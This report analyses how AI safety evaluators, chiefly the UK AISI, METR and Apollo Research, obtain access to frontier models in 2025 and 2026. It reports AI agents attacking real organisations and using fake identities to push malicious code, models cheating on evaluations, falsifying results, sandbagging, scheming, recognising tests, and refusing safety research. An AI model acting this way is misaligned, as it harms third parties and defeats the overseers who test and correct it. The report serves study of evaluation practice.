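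The Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025, the first public overview of results from the AI Security Institute (AISI), focused on language models released between 2022 and October 2025. According to BABL AI's *UK Report Warns Frontier AI Capabilities Are Advancing Faster Than Safety Safeguards* (2025), the institute drew on evaluations of more than 30 systems and found universal jailbreaks in every one it tested for them. It also found that the length of the cyber tasks that models could complete without human oversight was doubling about every eight months. At that rate, a limit of one hour would rise to almost three hours after a year and eight hours after two. In May 2026, AISI reported that the doubling had become faster.

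These figures are probably more useful to governments than to developers, who already know what their own models can do. They also give the public some information from a programme whose detailed results mostly stay private.

### Influence over safeguards and over releases

AISI's testing of new models has clearly led to changes. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, citing the government's annual report, credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in pre-release evaluations, and the 2025 accounts describe repairs to several of them. Developers also describe outside testing in system cards, the documents they publish alongside new models. OpenAI refers readers to the cards for GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent for more on its work with external testers.

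There is much less evidence that the institute influences whether and when a developer releases a model. Neither company describes a launch that AISI stopped or delayed. The UK government claims in its factsheet that the institute's work helps companies "make risk-aware deployment decisions", but gives no example of such a decision.

The timing of the tests suggests that they did not determine when products launched. OpenAI says it deliberately did not tie the work to an individual launch, and both products came out while testing continued. Anthropic says that government testers found weaknesses in its filters both before and after deployment. The Trends Report supports this reading. If AISI found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested for one, and the companies released those systems anyway, such a finding is not enough to stop a release.

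Releasing a model with a known weakness can be defensible. A jailbreak that takes an expert days to build and triggers alerts in the process is much less dangerous than one a novice can copy in minutes. AISI may also have caused short, undisclosed delays, since fixing a flaw before launch takes time.

Still, the documented influence is on matters where the developer and the public largely want the same thing. Anthropic and OpenAI don't want their products to help someone make a biological weapon, so they have good reason to close a gap when AISI shows them one. A recommendation to postpone a valuable product while competitors went ahead would be a harder test of AISI's influence. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee points out in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that AISI is not a regulator and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee "action when public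 and company safety assessments differ".

### Candour and dependence

AISI's dependence on developers also gives it a reason to soften or omit embarrassing findings, because it needs each company to share its next model. techUK (2024), the trade association for the British technology industry, reported early on that AISI would not publish detailed results or methods, to prevent manipulation. This precaution is sensible, because a developer could train a model to pass a published test, but it would also make it hard for outsiders to notice if AISI had toned down a finding.

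AISI can reply that it publishes unwelcome results about its partners' models. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, by Souly, Kirk and colleagues, tested whether four models would sabotage safety research when working as coding assistants inside an AI company. It found no confirmed sabotage, but reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 frequently refused to engage with safety work. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated way of producing universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. On 28 September, days after news of the White House request to withhold models from Britain, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models.

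The exchange with developers also encourages AISI to be frank with them in private, because a company that spends staff time on outside testing gains little from a report that leaves out its model's flaws. If AISI softens anything, it is more likely to do so in its public reports, which Parliament and the public have to rely on.

The published criticism shows that AISI is willing to embarrass a partner. Outsiders can't tell how often it has chosen not to, because they don't know what remains unpublished. Judging by its announcements, AISI has not had to say publicly that a partner should not have released a model.

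### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026 AISI reported an embarrassing episode from its own testing. It was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for testing attacks, and had set seven models a hacking challenge. It gave the models internet access so they could download tools as a human attacker would. It also switched off the developers' cyber filters, which it could do because the companies treated it as a trusted partner.

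Between 25 and 28 July, some of the AI agents took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives the following numbers.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **122** | **10** | **19** |

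Nine runs in 43 is not a reliable estimate of how often Mythos 5 would behave this way elsewhere. A single agent took most of the actions in one sustained effort. The runs were not independent either, because one agent left instructions and account details in public that later agents found and used.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI's investigation found that no real-world harm resulted, but the institute admitted that several cases came close to causing harm and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

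On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic leaving a test system. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour, and the institute published its report on 4 August. AISI was fairly frank about its own part in the incident. It had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier, weaker models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved. Its monitoring was not designed to watch this kind of test in real time. Mistakes in the instructions led some agents to believe that they could not solve the task by legitimate means, although agents with correct instructions also misbehaved. AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction.

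The institute was less convincing when it described the incident as exactly the kind of behaviour it exists to uncover "in a controlled evaluation". It had set out to measure hacking ability, and it learned what the agents were doing from a general security alert. It also had recent warnings from its own research. In March it had published a test of whether agents could escape from sandboxes, the isolated environments where evaluators run them. On 21 July, four days before the unsanctioned actions began, it reported that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations.

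Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, wrote that AISI had "accidentally attacked other companies". In a statement quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), Anthropic called for a broader conversation about safe evaluation and said it looked forward to working with AISI on the investigation.

Anthropic was in a poor position to blame the institute. On 30 July it had disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests at another evaluation partner, where someone had mistakenly left the internet connection open. Anthropic eventually counted four such incidents. OpenAI had also disclosed that its models had escaped from a sealed sandbox. AISI, a private evaluator and a leading developer had all failed at containment in the same summer, which probably limited the damage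 to AISI's standing relative to that of the other two.

On 23 October AISI and Anthropic published separate analyses of why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the test in simulation for AISI. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the exercise. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar problems in other companies' models, though Mythos 5's were particularly prominent.

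Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms the count of nine runs and notes that open internet access used to be standard in AISI's cyber tests but no longer is. Anthropic called its model's use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the two organisations disagreed about why newer models did better. The possible explanations were improved training and greater awareness of being tested. AISI did not simply adopt Anthropic's explanation, which is some evidence of its independence.

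### What the failure cost AISI

The incident gave developers a reason to doubt that AISI would handle their models safely. The clearest evidence of a cost comes from Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August. The company had paused all external cyber evaluations of unreleased models after the summer's incidents. It resumed them after asking every organisation that tests such models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to new practices:

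- run the tests in a hardened sandbox, without internet access by default;
- check beforehand that the sandbox holds and that the task has a solution;
- tell the model explicitly which targets and actions are out of bounds;
- monitor each run as it happens and stop it if the model goes beyond them.

A tester that needs internet access must now decide with Anthropic whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that exceeds its limits. Before July, AISI made this decision itself.

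The incident contributed to a temporary loss of access and then to stricter terms. But Anthropic applied the pause and the new practices to outside testers in general, including any that had done nothing wrong. It also briefly paused its own cyber evaluations and adopted the same practices internally. It was responding to a weakness in how the whole field ran these tests, and does not seem to have singled AISI out.

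As a precaution of its own, AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and began auditing past ones for similar behaviour. It also planned an independent review by METR, a non-profit evaluator. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), dated 1 October, reports that the institute had tightened internet controls, introduced live monitoring and changed how it designs tests, with support from the NCSC. AISI resumed most of its evaluation work that week, about a month after Anthropic announced that external cyber testing could restart.

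The White House request became public on 24 September, while AISI's own pause was still in force, and the case for a connection between the two rests on that timing. The reported reason for the request was that the developers are American companies, not how AISI ran its tests. Cavanaugh and Camilleri also attribute the interruption to the White House. A connection remains possible, because The Record reported that the summer's disclosures had rattled policymakers, and an official who already wanted American agencies to go first could have used the incident as an argument.

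Anthropic may have been willing to continue because AISI's earlier findings had earned it some forgiveness. The institute's openness about its mistakes may also have helped. A less flattering explanation is that Anthropic could hardly cut off a government tester that had just published an embarrassing report about Mythos 5 without seeming to retaliate. Anthropic also learned something valuable from the failed test, because the incident revealed a serious fault in the model. If AISI carelessly leaked confidential model details, the developer would get no such benefit, and developers might be much less patient.

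AISI had spent years finding faults in developers' safeguards. In August a developer set standards for its outside testers, telling them how to run their evaluations. In October AISI set out to shape developers' practices more broadly. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) follows a commitment by the prime minister to work towards principles and standards for developing the most capable systems securely. AISI argues that risks now appear earlier, while companies are still developing a model, and that several existing practices have not kept up. A test shortly before release would come too late for some of those risks.

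AISI wants to develop its recommendations with companies and others, and does not seek to make them compulsory. It suggests that they could later inform formal technical standards. Such standards could still apply if one developer's attitude changed, and could cover companies that never share a model with Britain. Until someone formally adopts them, though, AISI will also depend on developers' goodwill to follow its recommendations.

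## METR, Apollo Research and other national institutes

AISI has skilled staff, a government behind it and ties to British intelligence, so its record cannot show which of these advantages developers value most. METR and Apollo Research, two private groups, make a clearer comparison because neither has legal powers, classified knowledge or a market to offer. METR is a Berkeley-based non-profit that studies whether developers could lose control of advanced AI agents. Apollo Research is a London-based company that looks for deception in models.

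METR had access to frontier models before any government had an AI safety institute. Under its old name, ARC Evals, it tested GPT-4 and Claude. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* dates that work to March 2023, two months before Sunak met the three chief executives in Downing Street. Neither a market nor state secrets can explain this early access, though personal ties might, since Paul Christiano had worked at OpenAI.

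### METR's tests of OpenAI's models

METR's main measure is the time horizon. To calculate it, METR gives a model tasks that take skilled people anywhere from seconds to many hours, and finds the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

OpenAI gave METR a first version of GPT-5 on 10 July 2025, four weeks before release, and the evaluation took three weeks. An AI monitor that reviewed the model's written reasoning helped METR judge that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the monitor also caught many cases of cheating. METR also sent OpenAI a checklist of questions about the model, and the answers made METR more confident in its results.

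METR's November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max includes an unusually exact log of the evaluation. METR received an early version of the model on 4 November and a later one on 7 November. On 12 November, OpenAI warned METR that a bug might have affected the later version and said METR should ideally rerun its tests. METR sent OpenAI a draft report on 14 November and published on 19 November. The evaluation officially took two weeks, but METR collected its main results after the warning, so it had at most a week to do so.

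METR could read the model's reasoning through a special connection, but had no guarantee that OpenAI would not store its queries. British officials had secured a promise of no logs in 2023, so METR's terms were weaker in this respect. METR also accepted several assurances from OpenAI that it could not check, including that training had not directly pushed the model to hide misaligned reasoning and that OpenAI had shared any technique known to improve the model's performance drastically. METR examined 81 records of the model's reasoning and found no sign of deliberate underperformance, but could not rule it out.

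For GPT-5.6 Sol, in June 2026, OpenAI provided the final model, a "railfree" version, the raw reasoning and updated answers to METR's questions. This time the test itself broke down. METR (2026) detected more cheating than in any public model it had run on the same setup. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated these attempts:

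| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR can measure reliably |

METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement, so it relied on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. Its conclusion therefore depended partly on the developer's own numbers. METR added that an ordinary pre-release test cannot establish whether models are learning to evade their developer's monitoring, because doing so would require deep access to the company's internal systems.

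METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement in both cases, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. The two sides had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and METR says it changed none of its conclusions in response to the review. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warns readers not to treat these evaluations as formal oversight.

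### From model tests to work inside the companies

METR obtained better terms in early 2026, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI joined a pilot assessment of the AI agents they use internally. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and told it how staff used and monitored the models. None had the right to approve the public report. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start small "rogue deployments" (groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission) but could not make them very hard to shut down.

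The companies could also redact or anonymise non-public details about themselves, and any company that had not yet approved the use of its information could leave the pilot without METR telling the public. METR admits in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to the main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR has said that its need for good relationships affected its judgement calls, but outsiders can only guess whether AISI softens its public reports for the same reason.

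METR also reviews developers' own risk assessments. In May 2026, it published a review of part of an Anthropic risk report, in which Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low (METR, 2026). METR also published an updated review but recommended the original, which assessed the report as METR first received it. According to its list of publications, METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's next risk report that autumn and tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its release in September.

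The same list shows METR's access getting deeper. In March 2026 one of its staff finished three weeks of attacking part of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring agents, a project proposed by an Anthropic employee, and found several new vulnerabilities. In October METR published the results of a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, carried out with Redwood Research. This is the order one would expect if skill earns access, because OpenAI's invitation followed useful findings at Anthropic. OpenAI may have had other reasons, though, since its agents had caused several serious incidents over the summer.

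METR has had security problems too. Earlier in 2026, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and they later probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. It protects unreleased models mainly by limiting who knows about them. Only the researchers directly involved get the details, and they refer to each model by a codename (METR, 2026). METR disclosed the incidents on 31 August and published its evaluation of Opus 5.5 three weeks later, so the incidents evidently did not end its access.

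METR takes no payment from developers for evaluations, though it accepts free use of their models. It refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies. Donors pledged about $71 million to METR in the six months to August 2026. METR lists AISI as a funder and gets a small part of its income from a contract with the EU's AI Office, so it has some government support, though much less than AISI has.

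### Apollo Research and the early Claude Opus 4

Apollo tests for what it calls scheming, when a model covertly pursues goals its developer did not intend. Its most consequential evaluation was of an early version of Claude Opus 4. Apollo found more strategic deception in it than in any other frontier model it had studied, and advised Anthropic not to deploy that version. Anthropic released a later version on 22 May 2025 and allowed Apollo to publish a comparison, which appears in *More capable models are better at in-context scheming*. There is no public example of AISI giving such direct advice about a release. However, Apollo was judging an unfinished version, and it is not publicly known how much its advice affected the final model.

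Apollo also ran 26 evaluations on GPT-5 before its release that August. In some scenarios, the model gave auditors falsified measurements or broke an explicit promise not to use a forbidden tool. It behaved this way less often than OpenAI's earlier o3, according to Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*.

In a short test of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Apollo found evidence that the model sometimes underperformed on purpose and often recognised that it was being tested. This recognition is a serious problem for Apollo's tests, because a model that spots a test may behave better during it. When Apollo received Claude Opus 4.6 the following January, it decided that useful experiments would take too long to develop and declined to give a formal assessment. Anthropic released the model on 5 February, 12 days after Apollo received the first version.

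This is the closest thing to a refusal in either group's record, and it came from the tester. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* page, which runs to July 2026, lists no Anthropic model after Opus 4.6. Of its 16 entries, 12 are for OpenAI, three for Anthropic and one for Meta. Anthropic may have stopped offering access on terms that Apollo could accept, but Apollo's priorities had also changed. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) describes evaluations as now the company's second priority, behind research into how scheming might arise in future models.

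In joint research on o3, OpenAI let Apollo go beyond querying the model and edit its written reasoning, to see whether awareness of a test changed its behaviour. Removing the passages in which o3 speculated about being tested raised its rate of covert misbehaviour from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such passages lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. An ordinary test would therefore have made o3 look safer than it was.

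Reading a model's reasoning does not always reveal that it is aware of being tested. Anthropic examined the internal states of Claude Mythos Preview and found unspoken awareness of being tested at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for spoken awareness. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) asks for the kinds of access that developers' own testers use, including access to internal states. In September 2026, Apollo went further and argued that outside testers need the same access as employees, because tests of a finished model could not have caught problems that began much earlier in development. After two years of regular pre-release work, Apollo's technical skill had still not earned it the access it considers necessary.

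Apollo generally asks developers to pay a fair market price for its work. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) rules out fees that depend on the results, as well as other grants or investments from companies Apollo expects to evaluate. But in January 2026 Apollo became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social mission, and took money from investors. It now sells software that monitors coding agents. Apollo Research (2026) said it would give priority to customers at the frontier of developing or using such agents, who could include companies whose models it tests.

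Developers have given model access to both METR, which refuses payment, and Apollo, which asks for it. Payment therefore doesn't seem to determine whether an evaluator gets access, though it may affect how much the public should trust the evaluator's findings.

### Who gets more time

State backing doesn't seem to get a tester much time. The figures below come from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, which miclchen compiled from developers' and evaluators' reports using an AI model and then spot-checked.

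| Model | Release | Private testers | Government testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR: about a week | – |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR: 7 days | – |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR: 3 weeks | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | Apollo: under a week | AISI: under a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR: 2 weeks | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | – | AISI: 8 days; CAISI: one week |
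| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Apollo: under 12 days | AISI: 3 working days; CAISI: one week |

A dash means only that the compilation has no figure. Even METR's three weeks with GPT-5, about 15 business days, fell short of the 20 that the EU's Code of Practice treats as appropriate. Anthropic gave everyone roughly a week, and described the Sonnet 4.5 arrangement as "fairly short notice". The launch date probably mattered more than which organisation was asking. Opus 4.6 is a partial exception, since CAISI had more time than AISI despite its much smaller budget. That might reflect CAISI's place in the American government, but it is a single case.

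### The other national institutes

The other national institutes have the state backing that METR and Apollo lack. Britain founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in 2024 with the United States, the EU, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada, France, Kenya and Australia. Germany, Brazil, Israel and China have since set up institutes, according to CEPA.

The cases of Australia and Canada suggest that an alliance with Washington was not enough to get Claude Mythos in April 2026. Japan did not receive the model for safety testing either, though it is also a close American ally and its population of more than 120 million is much larger than Britain's. If alliance and market size together were enough, Japan should have had at least as good a claim as Britain.

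That does not prove Britain's testers were better. Anthropic considered Mythos dangerous and may have wanted as few outside testers as possible. If so, it would have chosen the foreign institute it already knew, and AISI's advantage would come partly from having started early. Separating skill from this early start would require comparing the teams directly, for example by having each institute test the same model.

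The network's joint exercises could provide such a comparison, but they cannot show whom developers trust with unreleased models. The first, in November 2024, used Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had released publicly that July, so no institute needed the company's permission to take part. Such exercises can still help a new institute show its ability, as early tests of public models did for AISI.

A developer may also turn away a good team because it already has enough testers. CEPA warns that companies could face overlapping evaluations and conflicting standards if every government develops its own. Suppose, as an invented example, that a missed flaw would cost a developer $40 million and each testing team independently has a 25% chance of finding it. Each team also costs the developer $4 million in delay, staff time and risk of leaks, but brings $2 million in reputation and goodwill, for a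 net cost of $2 million. The first team's testing is worth $10 million. Each later team's testing is worth three-quarters as much as the one before, because others may already have found the flaw. The sixth team's testing is worth about $2.4 million, so the developer accepts it. The seventh's is worth about $1.8 million, so the developer refuses it, even though that team is as skilled as the first.

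A latecomer can avoid this problem by looking for different flaws. METR focuses on what agents can do on their own and Apollo on deception, so neither simply repeats AISI's work on biological safeguards. Institutes could also share results, but AISI keeps many of its findings private, so a second institute may have to repeat its tests.

### What small numbers allow

None of the bodies in this table has a legal power to make a developer hand over an unreleased model.

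| Body | Known resources | Home market | Best documented access |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | 27 technical staff named on its website; $71 million in recent pledges | None to offer | Strongest internal models of four companies, with raw reasoning |
| Apollo Research | Investors, evaluation fees and some philanthropy | None to offer | Unreleased models from three companies; edited o3's reasoning in joint research |
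| AISI | Over 100 technical staff; £66 million a year | About 70 million people | Unreleased models and safeguards from several companies, including Mythos |
| CAISI | $10 million a year | United States | Unreleased models and safeguard details from OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Institutes of Japan, Canada and Australia | State backing | Japan larger than Britain, the other two smaller | Did not receive Mythos for safety testing in April 2026 |

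METR's record is good evidence that a skilled private group can gain access without state backing, and can gain more as it proves useful. It has about a quarter as many technical staff as AISI, yet it has worked inside two developers and examined the internal models of four. Skill does not guarantee access, as AISI's experience with Gemini 2.5 Pro showed. There is no clear case of a developer giving access to a weak team, but such a team would have little to publish, so outsiders might never hear of it.

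Developers may also like private evaluators because they are easy to control. A company that can approve a report, or withdraw from an assessment without anyone knowing, risks much less embarrassment than one that lets a government test its models. The pilot of early 2026 is evidence against this, because the four companies accepted a public report they could not veto. However, they could still have withdrawn without anyone knowing, and METR has not said whether any other company did.

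The sample is also small and selective. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* mapped 519 evaluations in 75 system cards and found that developers had done 68% of them themselves. The same few outside groups did much of the rest, and some took money from developers whose models they helped evaluate. Groups that asked for access and never got it do not appear in system cards. METR and Apollo show that private groups can get access, but without a record of failed requests, nobody can say how often technical skill is enough to get it.

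## Claude Mythos in 2026, tested in Britain and delayed for the EU

The EU is one of the few organizations publicly known to have gone without a model they wanted to test. It spent five months trying to get access to Claude Mythos, while AISI had the first version by April 2026. The two cases involved the same developer and family of models, so they are about as close a comparison as is available in this field.

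Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April and gave it only to selected partners, under its Project Glasswing programme, so that they could find and repair flaws in important software before attackers could exploit them. According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*, Anthropic chose 12 American technology companies as its inner circle, including Apple, Microsoft and Amazon, and gave access to another 40 organisations that it did not name. AISI also received the model, but to measure how dangerous it was.

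### Britain's results after six days

The AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* on 13 April. It describes two kinds of test. In capture-the-flag challenges, a model must find a weakness in a target system and exploit it to retrieve a hidden "flag". Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025.

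Each of these challenges tests a single skill, but a real attack takes many steps across several machines. AISI had therefore built a simulated company network, "The Last Ones", in which an attacker needs 32 steps to get from first reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates that a person would take 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, and did so in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16.

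Ten attempts are too few to give a reliable success rate. The 95% confidence interval for three successes in ten attempts is about 7% to 65%. Since three attempts reached all 32 steps, the other seven must have averaged about 18, which is not much better than Opus 4.6. The result is important because it shows that a model could now complete the whole attack.

The simulated network was also easier to attack than many real ones. It had no active defenders or defensive software, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would have set off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems once it had access to the network, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The model failed to complete a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which is built around industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary computer systems,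 so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack the equipment. AISI limited each attempt to 100 million tokens, and the model was still improving at that limit, so an attacker with more money might get further.

Two days after AISI published its findings, the government sent business leaders an open letter about the threat and how to respond (Farrell, 2026, *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos*). British ministers therefore had their own experts' measurements when they decided what to tell companies.

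AISI published its results six days after Anthropic's announcement. It could publish quickly because it had tracked models' hacking abilities since 2023 and already had the simulated network and earlier models' scores for comparison. It may also have had the model for longer than six days, since it doesn't give the dates of its tests.

### Five months of talks with the EU

In April, Politico asked officials from eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe about Mythos. Only Germany's BSI confirmed being in talks with Anthropic, according to The Decoder. The talks gave the BSI some insight into how the model worked but no chance to test it. ENISA would not say whether it was in contact with the company. The AI Office was in regular contact with Anthropic under the EU's Code of Practice, but the Commission did not answer when asked whether those conversations covered Mythos.

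On 6 May the European Parliament's internal market committee held a hearing on the subject. Anthropic declined to attend, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. LaCasse reports in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* that Lucilla Sioli, the director of the AI Office, told the committee that talks with the company had not led to access. She also said that her office's analysis had found significant capabilities in the model. Without access, her staff could not test the model themselves and presumably relied on what Anthropic and Britain's AISI had published.

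OpenAI then approached the Commission without being asked. *OpenAI plans to give EU access to latest ChatGPT model* (Newman and Figueiredo, 2026) reports that on 11 May the company said it planned to offer the AI Office two models, GPT-5.5 and the more specialised GPT-5.5-Cyber. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* quotes the Commission's spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, contrasting OpenAI's "proactively offering" access with the "good exchanges" in four or five meetings with Anthropic. Regnier avoided saying whether the Commission had requested Mythos.

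Pressure on Anthropic grew through May. Thirty members of the European Parliament from six political groups called for ENISA to get access. Euro-area finance ministers and the European Central Bank also pressed for access because Mythos had found flaws in software that European banks use. At the end of the month, Commission officials flew to San Francisco. Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026) reported beforehand that they planned to ask Anthropic to make the model available to the EU.

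Anthropic told the Commission that weekend that ENISA could join Project Glasswing, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic is finally giving the EU access to Mythos* quotes an ENISA spokesperson as saying that "the conditions are still being agreed". Twelve days later the US government barred foreign nationals from using the newest version, Mythos 5, and a related, more restricted model, Fable 5. Some news reports listed ENISA among the organisations that lost access. That seems wrong, because the Commission said on 1 July that the offer had "not yet concretely materialized in effective access", according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026).

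On 10 September the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5. *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (Newman, 2026) reports that ENISA had already received OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber and then GPT-6 Astra.

The wait lasted 156 days from the announcement of Mythos Preview, and the obstacles changed along the way.

| Period in 2026 | Days | State of the EU's access to Mythos |
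|---|---|---|
| 7 April to 1 June | 55 | Talks, but no offer |
| 1 June to 12 June | 11 | Offer made, terms under discussion |
| 12 June to 30 June | 18 | US export order in force |
| 30 June to 2 August | 33 | Order lifted, talks continue |
| 2 August to 10 September | 39 | AI Office's enforcement powers in force; access confirmed on the last day |

The export order was in force for only 18 of the 101 days between the offer and the confirmation, but its effects may have lasted longer. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reports that Mythos 5 remained available only to approved American organisations after the order ended. However, AISI was running Mythos 5 by 25 July, in the test that went wrong, so at least one foreign government body had access.

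AISI also used Mythos 5, so British and EU access to the same model can be compared. The documented gap is 47 days, though AISI may have received the model well before 25 July. The usual figure of five months is a less fair comparison, because it measures from Britain's access to the Preview to the EU's access to a later model.

### Why Britain came first

Schaefer (2026), in *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*, written for The Parliament Magazine, quotes Harry Law, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, who calls the AI Office "an unknown quantity" and contrasts it with AISI's "proven track record". Law, interpreting the decision from outside the company, suggested that Anthropic may have wanted only the best outside testers while limiting the risk of leaks and the burden of bureaucracy. Only the first of these considerations concerns the ability to find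 flaws, so a highly skilled team in a slow or leak-prone institution would still fail on the other two.

The Decoder similarly argues that Europe lacked a body that could work with Anthropic at the same technical level. Anthropic had signed the EU's Code of Practice, so it was not refusing to deal with European regulators in general. The AI Office also had more than 125 staff, so size alone did not explain the difference.

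EU law can't be the whole explanation, because Japan, Canada and Australia also went without Mythos in April and none of them is subject to the AI Act. Anthropic had singled out Britain for access and left the EU out along with those three countries.

British financial institutions had also received Mythos by 1 June, according to The Next Web, before any EU institution had. AISI's skill can't directly explain why Anthropic gave them access, since evaluating frontier models is not their business. AISI's work may have made Anthropic more comfortable with British partners generally, but London's importance as a financial centre or Britain's ties with Washington could explain the access just as well.

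#### Secure handling

The EU was not ready to receive the model when Anthropic offered it. Pisonero Hernández's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* quotes a source close to the talks on secure access on the European side: "We must put in place an appropriate framework." Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model* reports that the EU first had to set up a mechanism with suitable safeguards. Regnier had given no details in May when journalists asked how the Commission would protect a model if it got one.

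In July the European Commission announced that it would work with ENISA on a blueprint for access to advanced models for cybersecurity. It was also developing a secure testing platform, due by the end of 2026. In 2023, when the stakes were lower, Britain had settled many questions about access and testing with developers.

This partly supports the credibility explanation, because handling a model safely is half of what credibility means. But the missing arrangements were not the whole obstacle. ENISA started testing in September, months before the new platform was due, so the two sides must have found some arrangement that did not depend on it. The need for secure handling also can't explain why Anthropic made no offer for the first 55 days, unless the company had already judged the EU unready. It could have started the same discussion by making the offer in April.

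#### Washington's objections

At the end of April, the US government opposed Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to about 120 companies, as The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026) reports. Officials worried about security and computing capacity, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Anthropic had just begun to repair relations with the administration after refusing to let the military use its models without conditions. It had good reason to avoid another quarrel, particularly over giving a powerful hacking tool to foreigners.

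This objection could explain much of the delay in May. It explains April less well, because it became public more than two weeks after AISI published its results. Officials may have objected privately before that, but if so, they either approved of AISI's access or did not object strongly enough to prevent it.

By the end of May Anthropic was willing to offer Mythos to ENISA. It is not public whether the White House had changed its mind or the company went ahead anyway. The export order then took the decision away from Anthropic for a time. Some early users, including the security firm Dragos, kept the older Preview version. Constantin (2026), in *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*, concludes that they kept access because of the export rule, not merit. For those weeks at least, that is hard to reconcile with the idea that developers simply reward good testers.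 The Commission evidently understood that the decision was not Anthropic's to make, since it raised the matter directly with the White House, according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026).

#### A regulator with no product to regulate

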